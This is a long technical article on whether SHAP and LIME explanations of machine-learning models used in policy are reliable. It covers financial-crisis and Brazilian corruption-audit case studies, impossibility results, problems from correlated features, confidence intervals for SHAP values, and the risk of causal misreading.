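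The explanations also show the shape of the relationships. Global credit growth made little difference to the predicted risk at low and medium levels but raised it sharply above a threshold that the paper puts at about 3% a year. Domestic credit growth and the global yield curve also interacted strongly. Most crises followed fast credit growth at home together with a yield curve abroad that was flat or inverted (short-term rates higher than long-term ones).

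The Shapley values show which variables contributed to the warning for each country. Before the crisis of 2007–08, global credit growth was the main reason for the high predicted risk in the United States and Sweden. In Spain, domestic credit growth also contributed strongly, which the researchers connect to the housing bubble there. These explanations are plausible, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because the researchers already knew the history.

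A more demanding check came from what the paper calls a Shapley regression. Because Shapley values do not measure accuracy, the researchers used them to predict whether a crisis actually followed. A low p-value in this test means that the observed match between a feature's Shapley values and real crises would be unlikely if the two were unrelated. These are six of the 12 features:

| Feature | Share of all mean absolute Shapley values | p-value |
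|---|---|---|
| Global yield curve slope | 23% | below 0.001 |
| Global credit growth | 18% | below 0.001 |
| Domestic yield curve slope | 11% | 0.001 |
| Domestic credit growth | 11% | below 0.001 |
| Debt service ratio | 5% | 0.472 |
| Stock prices | 4% | 0.039 |

The debt service ratio, which measures interest payments relative to income, moved the predictions slightly more than stock prices did, so an ordinary importance chart would have ranked it higher. But its Shapley values had no clear relation to actual crises. Testing Shapley values against actual crises gives some evidence about whether the model's patterns hold in the data, although it can only establish an association.

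Economists have long used the yield curve to predict recessions, which often accompany crises, so the researchers also tested whether it predicts crises without recessions. They used a logistic regression to look separately at the 26 pre-crisis observations for crises with no recession in the same year or the two years before. The domestic slope still helped to predict these crises, but the global slope did not. Part of the global slope's high ranking may therefore come from the recessions that accompany many crises, which the ranking alone could not have shown.

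Bluwstein and colleagues want explanations mainly for accountability. They argue that policymakers "cannot simply point to black box models to justify their interventions", and that Shapley values give officials reasons they can weigh alongside other evidence. This combines two of the five uses, adopting a model and deciding whether to act on a prediction, but the explanations are for the public as well as officials.

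The conclusion goes beyond what the model shows. It states that the analysis "does not necessarily say the above factors cause financial crises" but highlights that "they make a country more vulnerable", which is hard to read without a causal meaning. The policy advice is more modest, suggesting that regulators consider protective measures when credit growth is strong and interest rates are low. This could be sensible even if credit growth were only a warning sign, but it assumes that the measures work, and the model provides no evidence on that.

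### Corruption audits: checking a model before using it

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by lottery. About four times a year, it selected 50 to 60 of them and sent a team of 10 to 15 auditors to each for around two weeks. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021) asked whether a model could choose the municipalities better than a lottery.

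The features were 797 items from municipal budgets between 2001 and 2012. The outcome, taken from audit reports on 1,481 municipalities, was whether auditors had found serious irregularities, such as fraud or illegal procurement. Auditors found them in 42% of first audits. A boosted-tree model classified 72.3% of test cases correctly, compared with 56.0% for logistic regression and 58% for guessing "not corrupt" every time.

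This accuracy depends on how the researchers divided the data. Each case was one municipality in one year, so a municipality could appear in the training data for one year and in the test data for another. The corruption finding applied to a mayor's whole term, so both cases could share the same outcome. When Ash and colleagues kept all years of a municipality in the same part of the data, in an online appendix, accuracy fell to 62.5%, not far above guessing. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how the model would perform in municipalities the government had never audited.

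Ash and colleagues ranked the budget items by how often the trees split on them, not with SHAP or LIME. Split counts are among the measures that can score a feature lower when the model relies on it more. Agricultural spending and a tax on agricultural land tied for first, followed by spending on transport. Split counts have no sign, so the ranking does not show whether higher agricultural spending raises or lowers the predicted risk.

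The appendix adds an analysis that shows the direction of each effect. The researchers raised or lowered one budget item at a time by one standard deviation, left the others unchanged, and recorded how the prediction moved. Higher agricultural spending raised the predicted probability of corruption by one percentage point on average, but individual effects ranged from −25 to +58 points. Only 55 of the 454 items the model used moved the prediction in a consistent direction. Some of the altered budgets could not exist, since a surplus cannot grow while every item of revenue and spending stays the same. Even so, the results are a good reason not to summarise such a model with one number per feature. Ash and colleagues conclude that the model gives no one-to-one relationship between a budget item and predicted corruption.

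To check whether the ranking reflected real corruption, the researchers counted how often the audit reports mentioned each budget item. Items with more splits were mentioned somewhat more often, but the correlation was only 0.13 (p = 0.09). Health spending had by far the most mentions, about 190,000, yet it was not among the 35 items with the most splits. Mentions are a rough measure of corruption, because auditors can discuss an item without finding anything wrong with it.

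Ash and colleagues write that the results of this comparison support the view that their measure "captures activities that are indeed related to corruption". A correlation of 0.13 is weak support for that claim. The test-set accuracy is more direct evidence that budgets contain some information about corruption, and it does not depend on any explanation.

The explanation here serves mainly to build confidence in the model before anyone adopts it, while the policy proposal relies only on the predictions. In simulations, auditing the municipalities with the highest predicted risk found 84% more corrupt ones than the lottery did with the same number of audits. Targeting could also have found as many as the lottery with 45% fewer audits. The published version by Ash and colleagues (2025) likewise reports almost twice as many detections. Targeting would have affected political parties unequally,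 so the researchers also simulated equal audit rates for each party and found similar gains.

A reader could accept these simulations and still reject every statement about agricultural spending. Explanations might be more useful after auditors arrive in a municipality. Under the lottery system, auditors inspected a randomly selected list of federal transfers, but they might be able to use an explanation of the municipality's score to choose which accounts to examine first. Split counts cannot help with this because they are the same for every municipality. SHAP or LIME would give each municipality its own list, but someone would still have to test whether auditors who followed it found more corruption than auditors who worked from a random list.

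## Do the explanations say how the model would respond to a changed input?

Even in a model with one feature, the sign of a SHAP value does not show which way the prediction would move if the feature rose, and a value of zero does not mean that the prediction would stay the same. SHAP values therefore do not support even the most modest reading of an attribution, which treats it as a statement about the model alone.

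Suppose a model predicts twice the value of its only feature, which averages 5. A case with a value of 5 gets the baseline prediction of 10, so its SHAP value is zero, but raising the feature to 6 would raise the prediction to 12. The sign of a SHAP value can also mislead, as it did for the jobseeker whose six months out of work had a SHAP value of −6. In both cases, the SHAP value combines the model's response to the feature with the feature's distance from its average.

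An analyst who knows that the model is linear can find a feature's coefficient by dividing its SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, except at the average, where both are zero. This does not work for tree ensembles, which have no single coefficient for each feature.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects a whole family of methods. Their theorem applies to any method with two properties:

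- Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is what it would be if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a rich class. For any behaviour near the person's value of a feature, the class must include models that behave that way near that value and follow any chosen piecewise-linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Some of the background data must also lie outside the neighbourhood of the person's value.

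The proof constructs pairs of models that an attribution cannot tell apart:

1. Choose a behaviour near the person, such as a prediction that rises with the feature.
2. Take a model that uses only this feature. By linearity and completeness, the feature's attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction.
3. Adjust the model's predictions far from the person until the average produces whatever attribution is wanted. The behaviour near the person stays the same.
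4. Repeat the steps with a prediction that falls as the feature rises, and aim for the same attribution.

Three small decision trees show the result. Each predicts the risk of long-term unemployment from months out of work, with a quarter of jobseekers in each row, and the person to explain has been out of work for 12 months:

| Months out of work | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
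| 7–12 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 13–18 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 19 or more | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Average prediction | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| SHAP value at 12 months | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Change in prediction at 13 months | +20 | −20 | +20 |

Trees A and B give this person the same SHAP value, but their predictions respond to another month in opposite ways. Trees A and C make identical predictions from 7 to 18 months, yet their SHAP values have opposite signs. The theorem as stated does not cover trees, because their predictions change in steps rather than along straight lines. The table shows that the same construction works with steps, using only four leaves.

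Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on any rule for guessing the model's behaviour from an attribution. If a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every rising model, it is right no more than 20% of the time for some falling models. Someone who ignored the attribution and guessed "rising" 80% of the time would do equally well.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that SHAP misleads half the time in practice. To test ordinary models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded whether increases or decreases gave the higher output, and tried to predict that direction from the attributions. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of these tests, and also in tests of whether the output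 was sensitive to a feature at all. On the tabular data, LIME and the model's slope sometimes did much better.

These results don't transfer directly to policy models. The experiments included no tree ensembles, and they used a version of LIME that drew its artificial cases close to the person being explained instead of using the default bins. The slope doesn't help with trees because it is zero everywhere except where the prediction jumps.

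The theorem also concerns the explanation of a single case, and a set of explanations can reveal more. In tree A, jobseekers at 13 months have a SHAP value of +25 and those at 12 months have +5. The difference is exactly how much the prediction changes between 12 and 13 months, so a dependence plot would distinguish tree A from tree B. This method is less accurate when features interact. In the four-cell model of schooling and address, the SHAP values of address for rural and town jobseekers with low schooling are 17.5 points apart, but switching the address changes the prediction by 20. The other 2.5 points appear in the SHAP value of schooling.

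Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this kind of misreading. Researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer drug trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the estimated benefit to patients, but a value near zero can also come from effects that cancel out.

### Changing the input and running the model again

An analyst can test a changed input directly by entering the new value and seeing what the model predicts. For the jobseeker at 12 months, the analyst would enter 13 and see whether the model predicts 50% or 10%. This requires access to the model but no theory of attribution.

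Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many such queries an analyst needs when they cannot look inside the model. Suppose the output changes no faster than the input, and the analyst wants to know whether the output moves by 0.01 anywhere as one feature rises by up to 0.05. By their formula, testing five random values would detect such a change at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that may all change together, the same task takes about 20,000 queries.

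Tree ensembles violate the assumption behind this formula because their predictions can jump. However, the effect of changing one feature can be calculated exactly, since the prediction can change only at the cut points stored in the trees. If the ensemble uses 300 different cut points for income, 301 predictions, one in each gap and one beyond each end, show exactly how the prediction for one person changes with income. The result is called an individual conditional expectation curve, which is a partial dependence curve without the averaging. Varying two features together, with 300 cut points each, would take about 90,000 predictions.

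The analyst still has to choose changes that make sense. In Han's broadband model, income appears both as its own feature and inside a product with education, so changing only one of these columns would describe a place that cannot exist. The result of one query is also a poor guide to other cases, as the altered Brazilian budgets showed. A query changes only the numbers entered into the model, so the model's prediction need not match what would happen if a programme changed the feature in the world.

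### Features that cannot change a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to define which features are relevant to a prediction. They look for sets of features that guarantee the prediction, meaning that if those features are fixed at the person's values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise.

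SHAP can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, show this with a tree of two yes/no features. With its numbers rescaled, the tree could be a model of unemployment risk:

| | Town address | Rural address |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling not low | 10% | 50% |
| Low schooling | 40% | 40% |

If each combination of schooling and address is equally common, the average predicted risk is 35%. A rural jobseeker with low schooling has a predicted risk of 40%, and the prediction would be the same at an urban address. The average prediction for all rural jobseekers is 45%. Schooling therefore adds 5 points if it is considered first and subtracts 5 if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is zero. Address adds 10 points if it is considered first and nothing if it is considered second, so its SHAP value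 is 5 points.

Changing the schooling would raise the prediction from 40% to 50%, while changing the address would leave it at 40%. A caseworker would naturally conclude from the explanation that the address mattered to this score and schooling did not.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extended the counterexamples to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes. They also proved that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never include an irrelevant feature, so someone trying to change a decision can ignore such features.

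How common the problem is in practice remains unclear. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that critics could suspect that the original examples are rare cases. Létoffé and colleagues ran the SHAP software on every possible input to six small trees. By my count of their results, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 43 of the 112 inputs (38%). But the trees came from an earlier paper about SHAP's failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary models.

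### Corrected scores and the defence of SHAP

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function, not to Shapley's formula, and propose a value function that equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, low schooling guarantees the prediction with or without the address, so schooling gets a score of 1 and address gets 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

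The corrected scores lack much of what makes SHAP attractive. They have no sign and are not in percentage points, so they do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, or by how much. When the output is a number, the analyst also has to choose a tolerance, the smallest shift that counts. Without one, almost every feature in a large ensemble would count as relevant, because almost all of them can shift the predicted risk slightly.

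The corrected scores are also hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, even for some models whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed quickly. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that a different score would not help, because even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for very simple classes of model.

A newer tool, nuSHAP, avoids the difficulty by checking the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so the guarantee could still fail for an untested case. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares nuSHAP's rankings of the top five features with SHAP's, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.43 for three boosted-tree models and between 0.69 and 0.84 for two single trees. The paper concludes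 that the two tools' results have "essentially no correlation", a description that fits the boosted trees better than the single trees. The comparison shows that the tools measure different things, but not which ranking is more useful.

Defenders of SHAP have replied mainly by pointing to its record. One defence that Létoffé and colleagues quote mentions discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Other researchers recommend that subject experts check the results. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity does not show that a method is rigorous, and that experts are prone to error when they check complex models. They want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP.

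A citation count or a successful application does not rebut the counterexample. A better defence is that SHAP values and relevance measure different things. The 5 points for address are correct in that a rural address raises the expected prediction when schooling is unknown, which an auditor might want to know. Even if we accept this defence, a SHAP value does not show what would change the person's score.

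### What one explanation reveals about a tree ensemble

Günther and colleagues propose a test of whether an explanation is informative, given what the reader already knows, for example that the model is a decision tree with at most six levels. They measure the complexity of a set of possible models by how well its members can fit random labels on a random sample of cases. An explanation is informative only if the models it leaves possible fit random labels less well, so ruling out a few trees is not enough.

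SHAP values pass this test only for trees of limited depth because of what they measure. Under the marginal value function, a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and on its predictions for inputs that share at least one exact value with the person. A deep tree can isolate other inputs in tiny leaves and predict anything there without changing the explanation. But a tree with at most six levels has no more than 64 leaves. If it needs all of them to fit a sample, it may be unable to also match the average prediction that the SHAP values reveal, so the explanation narrows the set of possible models.

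Boosted ensembles usually consist of shallow trees, but rewriting 500 trees of six levels as one tree could take up to 3,000 levels. The positive result covers single trees and does not settle the case of an ensemble with a fixed number of shallow trees. In a negative result closer to this case, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative even about models without interactions, which add up one function per feature, if each function can have any number of steps. Boosting with one-split trees produces models of this kind when there is no limit on the number of trees.

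Günther and colleagues consider the objection that a local explanation needs to account for only one decision. They reply that SHAP and similar methods examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, so their output should reveal something about that behaviour. This standard is so demanding that even a single changed input that reverses a decision counts as uninformative about deep trees, although it shows a rejected applicant exactly what the model would do with that input. The result is best understood as a warning against generalising from one explanation to other cases.

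Some explanations do pass the test for trees of any depth. One is an if-then rule of the kind Anchors produces, provided it holds for every input it covers. A rule that holds for only 95% of them does not pass. Another is the nearest input that would receive a different decision, because it guarantees that no smaller change would alter the decision. Most software finds only a nearby input, which does not guarantee this.

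For these reasons, Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations are adequate for auditing or for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region. A developer can also build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on, so an explanation alone is not enough to certify that a model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) extend this limit to post-hoc methods in general in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

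## Do the explanations reveal patterns in the data?

SHAP and LIME can reveal a pattern in the data only if the model has learned that pattern and the explanation describes it correctly. Analysts usually want to find a marginal effect, which is how the expected outcome differs between cases that differ slightly in one feature and are the same in all the others. The explanation will get this effect wrong if the model is poor or if the explanation misdescribes the model. These two errors need different remedies, but studies that test explanations against known patterns often don't separate them.

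Researchers often skip the question of whether the model matches the data. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, observe that explanations of scientific models are routinely treated as insight into the phenomenon itself. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tried to measure how common this is in business research. Their review, since extended to January 2026, covers 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. Of these, 97.8% used the explanations to judge feature importance and 75.4% used them to judge the direction of effects. They concluded that 42.5% of the papers presented explanations as evidence about real outcomes, not just about predictions. In the first version of the review, which covered 150 papers, the figure was 42%, and another 15%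 of papers were ambiguous.

The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. These figures show that the practice is common, but they are not precise estimates. The researchers stopped their general search at 150 papers, out of more than a thousand search results, so the sample is not random. Their written rule for classifying a paper also requires a severity score of 4 on a scale that ends at 3. The rule is strict, since it counts even "X is associated with higher Y" as a misuse if the statement refers to the real outcome. Such a statement may well be true, but the objection is that a SHAP value alone does not establish it.

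### Reading direction from SHAP values

To find out how often such statements are true, researchers can simulate data from a known formula, train a model on the data and compare the explanations with the formula. Wang and colleagues did this with 100 synthetic datasets in the first version of their paper. One measure compared the signs of each SHAP value and the feature's true coefficient, and the results improved when they divided each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean.

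This follows from the linear formula, in which a feature with a positive coefficient has a positive SHAP value only for people above the feature's average. That is half of people if the feature is symmetrically distributed, but only the 5% with a criminal record in the earlier example. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average recovers the coefficient. But even a perfect model would fail a test that uses only the raw signs, so failing it is not evidence that the model has missed the pattern in the data.

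Analysts who use dependence plots avoid this mistake, although interactions make the plots less exact. In the tree from the previous section, address matters only for people whose schooling is not low, raising their risk from 10% to 50%. Suppose that the tree matches the true risks perfectly and that the four kinds of jobseeker are equally common:

| | True difference between rural and town | Difference in the SHAP values of address |
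|---|---|---|
| Schooling not low | 40 | 30 (from −15 to +15) |
| Low schooling | 0 | 10 (from −5 to +5) |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

The plot shows the correct average effect, but it also shows an effect for a group that has none. With two unrelated features, the SHAP difference for each group is always halfway between that group's own difference and the average difference. The model is perfect, so the error comes from the explanation. It matters most to an agency that wants to know which groups a pattern applies to.

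In the current version of their paper, Wang and colleagues use a test similar to reading a dependence plot. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, with 10 to 30 features, a yes/no outcome, and different numbers of squared terms and interactions. For each dataset, they tried several kinds of boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, and kept the most accurate model. They then changed one feature at a time, recalculated its SHAP value, and checked whether the value moved in the same direction as the true outcome would. They did the same for LIME using its coefficients.

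Both methods did well on average for the five features they ranked highest, and SHAP did better than LIME, but the worst results were much lower. In some datasets, LIME got the direction right only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

The researchers also compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking, using a rank correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). SHAP's lowest scores were around 0.5. For comparison, a method that moved the most important of ten features to last place and left the other nine in the correct order would score 0.45.

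The errors in the ranking come mainly from the fitted models. Wang and colleagues obtained the "true" ranking by applying SHAP to the formula that generated the data, so any distortion from SHAP itself affects both rankings. Their results on accuracy support this interpretation. Among models with accuracies between 70% and 90%, SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.10 for each additional five percentage points of accuracy.

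They identify correlation between features as the most important data characteristic behind poor explanations. But their simulations include only one correlated pair of features, and in the 27 of 81 datasets with the highest of the three correlation settings, the second feature is an exact copy of the first. No method, including ordinary regression, could separate the contributions of two identical features. In the other datasets, almost all the features are independent, which is an easier case than most policy data.

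### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

This problem can arise even when features are not exact copies of each other. Suppose that half of jobseekers have low schooling, and that the true risk of long-term unemployment depends only on schooling, at 30% for those with low schooling and 10% for the others. Also suppose that 95% of jobseekers with low schooling live in the countryside and 95% of the others live in towns. One model uses only schooling and predicts the true risks. Another uses only address and predicts 29% for rural jobseekers and 11% for those in towns.

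Neither model gives anyone a risk above 50%, so both predict that no one will become long-term unemployed, and both are right for 80% of jobseekers. Mean squared error is a finer measure and favours the schooling model, but the address model would still have the lower error in roughly one in six test sets of 300 jobseekers.

SHAP gives all the credit to schooling in the first model (plus or minus 10 points) and all of it to address in the second (plus or minus 9 points). An analyst with the second model would report that rural jobseekers face a higher risk. They do face a higher risk on average than jobseekers in town, but address has no marginal effect, because it makes no difference among people with the same schooling.

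Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect. Noise makes the effect stronger, because when an outcome is hard to predict, as unemployment is, many different functions fit the data about equally well. In Han's broadband model, an example from policy work, removing 14 engineered features left accuracy unchanged but changed which feature ranked first.

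Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by keeping the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks across the ten models differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20. Some features varied far more. In one dataset, a feature ranked first out of 20 in one model and eleventh in another.

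Disagreement between the models' explanations can warn an analyst that the rankings may be wrong. Across the 81 datasets, the more similar the ten models' rankings were, the closer they tended to be to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Similarity in the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.09 with the accuracy of the SHAP rankings, so an analyst needs to compare the explanations themselves. The check is much weaker for direction, where the correlation for SHAP was 0.33.

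Agreement between models' explanations is less informative than disagreement because models can share a mistake. If an employment office had no data on schooling, ten accurate models might all rank address first because it is correlated with schooling. Averaging explanations across models is not a reliable solution either. According to the paper's main text, averaging improved SHAP's direction scores, but according to its appendix, averaging made them significantly worse. Serious errors remained in both accounts.

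### Is the model or the explanation at fault?

Real policy data usually have many weak correlations instead of one strong one. Cickovic and Serafino tested explanations on simulated data of this kind in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, written in their own names and not for the Bank. They created two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, with no interactions.

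They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, compared the rankings with the true coefficients for the top ten features, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

With independent features, the rank correlations were close to 1. With correlated features, the median correlations typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative ones. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up.

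Cickovic and Serafino blame the explanation methods, which they say are reliable only when features are independent. The linear regression can test this because it has the same form as the formula behind the data. With 50,000 rows, it should recover the coefficients almost exactly. If the features have the same spread, the standard error of a coefficient, measured per standard deviation of the feature, is about 0.4% of the standard deviation of the noise. Even if the other features account for 80% of a feature's variation, the standard error rises only to about 1% of the standard deviation of the noise.

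Given the correct coefficients and features with the same distribution, all four methods would produce the correct ranking, however strongly the features are correlated:

| Method | Result for a linear model with coefficient w |
|---|---|
| SHAP (marginal) | The mean absolute value is the size of w times the feature's average distance from its mean |
| LIME | The coefficient is proportional to w |
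| Partial dependence | The slope is w |
| Permutation importance | The mean squared error rises by 2w² times the feature's variance |

None of these results depends on the correlation between features. If the linear regression's rankings stayed close to the truth while those from the other models got worse, the other models would be the cause. If its rankings also got worse, the likely causes would be differences in the features' spread, near-duplicate features, very large noise or the use of a conditional value function. Cickovic and Serafino chart the four models separately but give only one range of medians in their text. The conclusion that the methods cause the errors depends on the linear regression results, so those results are worth checking first.

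Even weak correlations between features are likely to cause difficulty for tree ensembles, because many weak correlations can add up. Suppose that ten features each raise the outcome by 1 unit, that an eleventh has no effect, that every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.2. The covariance with the outcome, a measure of simple association, is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 for each of the ten real causes and 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 for the feature with no effect. At the first split of a tree, the feature with no effect therefore looks about 70% as good as a real cause. A random forest will often split on it, because few or none of the real causes are available at some splits. The problem would be smaller in the Bank of England data, which contain both positive and negative correlations that partly cancel out.

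More data and better tuning can reduce faults in the model. For the remaining problems, Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and reporting one result per group. In the unemployment example, the results for schooling and address differed completely between the two models, but a combined "schooling and address" group would get about 10 points in one model and 9 in the other. The analyst would have to give up any claim about which of the two matters, but the data barely supported such a claim.

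### Margins of error for SHAP values

Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. The tests require data that were not used to form the hypotheses. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, warn that choosing features with machine learning and then testing them by regression on the same data can make the results look more certain than they are.

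Other researchers have tried to attach statistical tests or margins of error to SHAP values directly. Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, developed the Shapley regression that Bluwstein and colleagues applied to financial crises. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derived confidence intervals for the averages that appear in SHAP bar charts. Spadaccini and colleagues built RuleSHAP, a model that produces an interval for each person's SHAP values. The three approaches estimate different things:

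| Approach | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley regression | How a feature's SHAP values relate to actual outcomes in new cases | The model approaches the true function as the data grow |
| Intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues | The mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value that a perfect model would have | Any mixture of two people's features could occur in reality |
| RuleSHAP | Each person's SHAP values, with a margin of error | Straight lines and if-then rules can describe the pattern, and the errors follow a normal distribution with constant spread |

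None of them corrects for a confounder that is missing from the data.

A Shapley regression begins with a model trained on one part of the data. The analyst calculates SHAP values for the other part and then regresses the actual outcomes on them:

y = β₀ + β₁φ₁ + … + β_dφ_d + error.

SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so if the model has learned the true function, the coefficients β₁ to β_d in a regression of the outcomes on the SHAP values should all be 1. A coefficient near zero means that the feature changes the predictions without a matching change in the outcomes. If each year out of work adds 4 points to a jobseeker's risk but the model has learned only 2, the coefficient will be about 2. The regression can therefore show that a model has understated a pattern, which a SHAP plot cannot.

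Flexible models need a lot of data to learn well, so Joseph makes the training part larger than the test part. The analyst can also rotate the two parts so that every case is in the test part once, and then report the median coefficient. But the regression can test only the patterns that the model uses. In the address-only model above, address would get a coefficient of about 1 and a small p-value, because rural jobseekers do have a higher risk. Schooling would have a SHAP value of zero for everyone, so the regression could not test it.

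Whitehouse and colleagues define SHAP values for the true regression function, E[Y | X = x], so that the values do not depend on which model the analyst has fitted. They use the marginal value function and estimate the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value for each feature. Calculating this average from a fitted model and adding an ordinary standard error does not work, because the standard error does not account for error in the fitted model. It would be valid only if that error shrank faster than 1/√n as the number of cases n grew, and even the error in a correctly specified linear regression does not shrink that fast.

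Averaging absolute SHAP values also prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling out. Suppose a feature has no effect, but noise in the model gives it SHAP values that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. If those values follow a normal distribution, their mean absolute value would be about 0.8 points, so the chart would show a visible bar for a feature that should have none.

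The corrected estimate adds terms based on the differences between actual outcomes and predictions, and on the errors in the estimated SHAP values. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where the usual theory does not apply, so Whitehouse and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that approaches the absolute value as the sample grows.

The assumption about mixtures of features will often be a problem in policy work. In the example where schooling and address agree for 95% of people, rural jobseekers without low schooling make up 2.5% of the population. They would make up 25% if the features were unrelated, so each of them has to represent ten people. If the two features always agreed, the assumption would fail completely. It also fails for features that cannot vary freely, such as the jail-booking counts and Han's product of income and education.

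RuleSHAP produces intervals for individual people, but it cannot add them to an existing random forest. It uses a forest only to suggest rules for a new model:

1. Fit a linear regression and keep its errors, so that the rules will describe only what straight lines miss.
2. Train a random forest on these errors, adding simulated noise to the outcomes so that the rules do not fit the data too closely.
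3. Turn the paths through the trees into if-then rules, including shorter versions of each rule.
4. Fit a Bayesian regression to the original features and the rules together. It pulls most coefficients towards zero and gives a range of plausible values for each.
5. Calculate marginal SHAP values for many plausible sets of coefficients. The middle 95% of the results for each person and feature is the interval.

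Spadaccini and colleagues applied RuleSHAP to health records of 10,000 people in the Netherlands to study cholesterol and blood pressure. They added four columns of random numbers as a check, and RuleSHAP detected no significant effect for any of them. It detected that the relation between age and cholesterol differed between men and women, most strongly above age 52. For blood pressure, a plain linear regression predicted about as well as RuleSHAP.

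In simulated data where noise made up about 80% of the variation in the outcome, RuleSHAP also separated real effects from noise better than two other Bayesian methods built from trees or rules. The same simulations included ordinary random forests, whose SHAP values matched the true effects poorly even in large samples. These forests could still predict reasonably well, so an analyst can't assume that the patterns in a forest's SHAP plots are real just because its predictions are reasonably good.

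In small samples, RuleSHAP's caution led it to miss a purely U-shaped effect that random forests partly recovered. If the risk of long-term unemployment were high for the youngest and oldest jobseekers and low in between, RuleSHAP might find no effect of age in the records of a few hundred people. The method is also still in development, according to *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, RC Trust's September 2026 report on a conference talk by Fokkema.

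## Do the explanations show what a policy would change?

SHAP and LIME do not generally show what would happen if a policy changed a feature, even when the model is accurate and the explanation describes it correctly. Both methods explain predictions, and a feature can help predict an outcome without affecting it. Reading an explanation causally requires further assumptions about how the data arose, and most policy data give little support for them.

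SHAP's own documentation contains a clear demonstration. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers of a company that sells subscriptions. One of the researchers is Lundberg, who co-created SHAP. They wrote the formulas behind the data, so they knew how each feature really affected renewals. They then trained an XGBoost model on eight features to predict who would renew. SHAP ranked the discount, advertising spending and the number of reported bugs as the three most important. These are the results for five of the features:

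| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported bugs | More reports, more renewals | None | Unmeasured confounder |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Slightly positive | Unmeasured confounder |
| Advertising | More spending, more renewals | None | Overlap with measured confounders |
| Sales calls | Positive, but too small | Positive | Overlap with a consequence of the calls |
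| Economy | Positive | Positive | No important difference |

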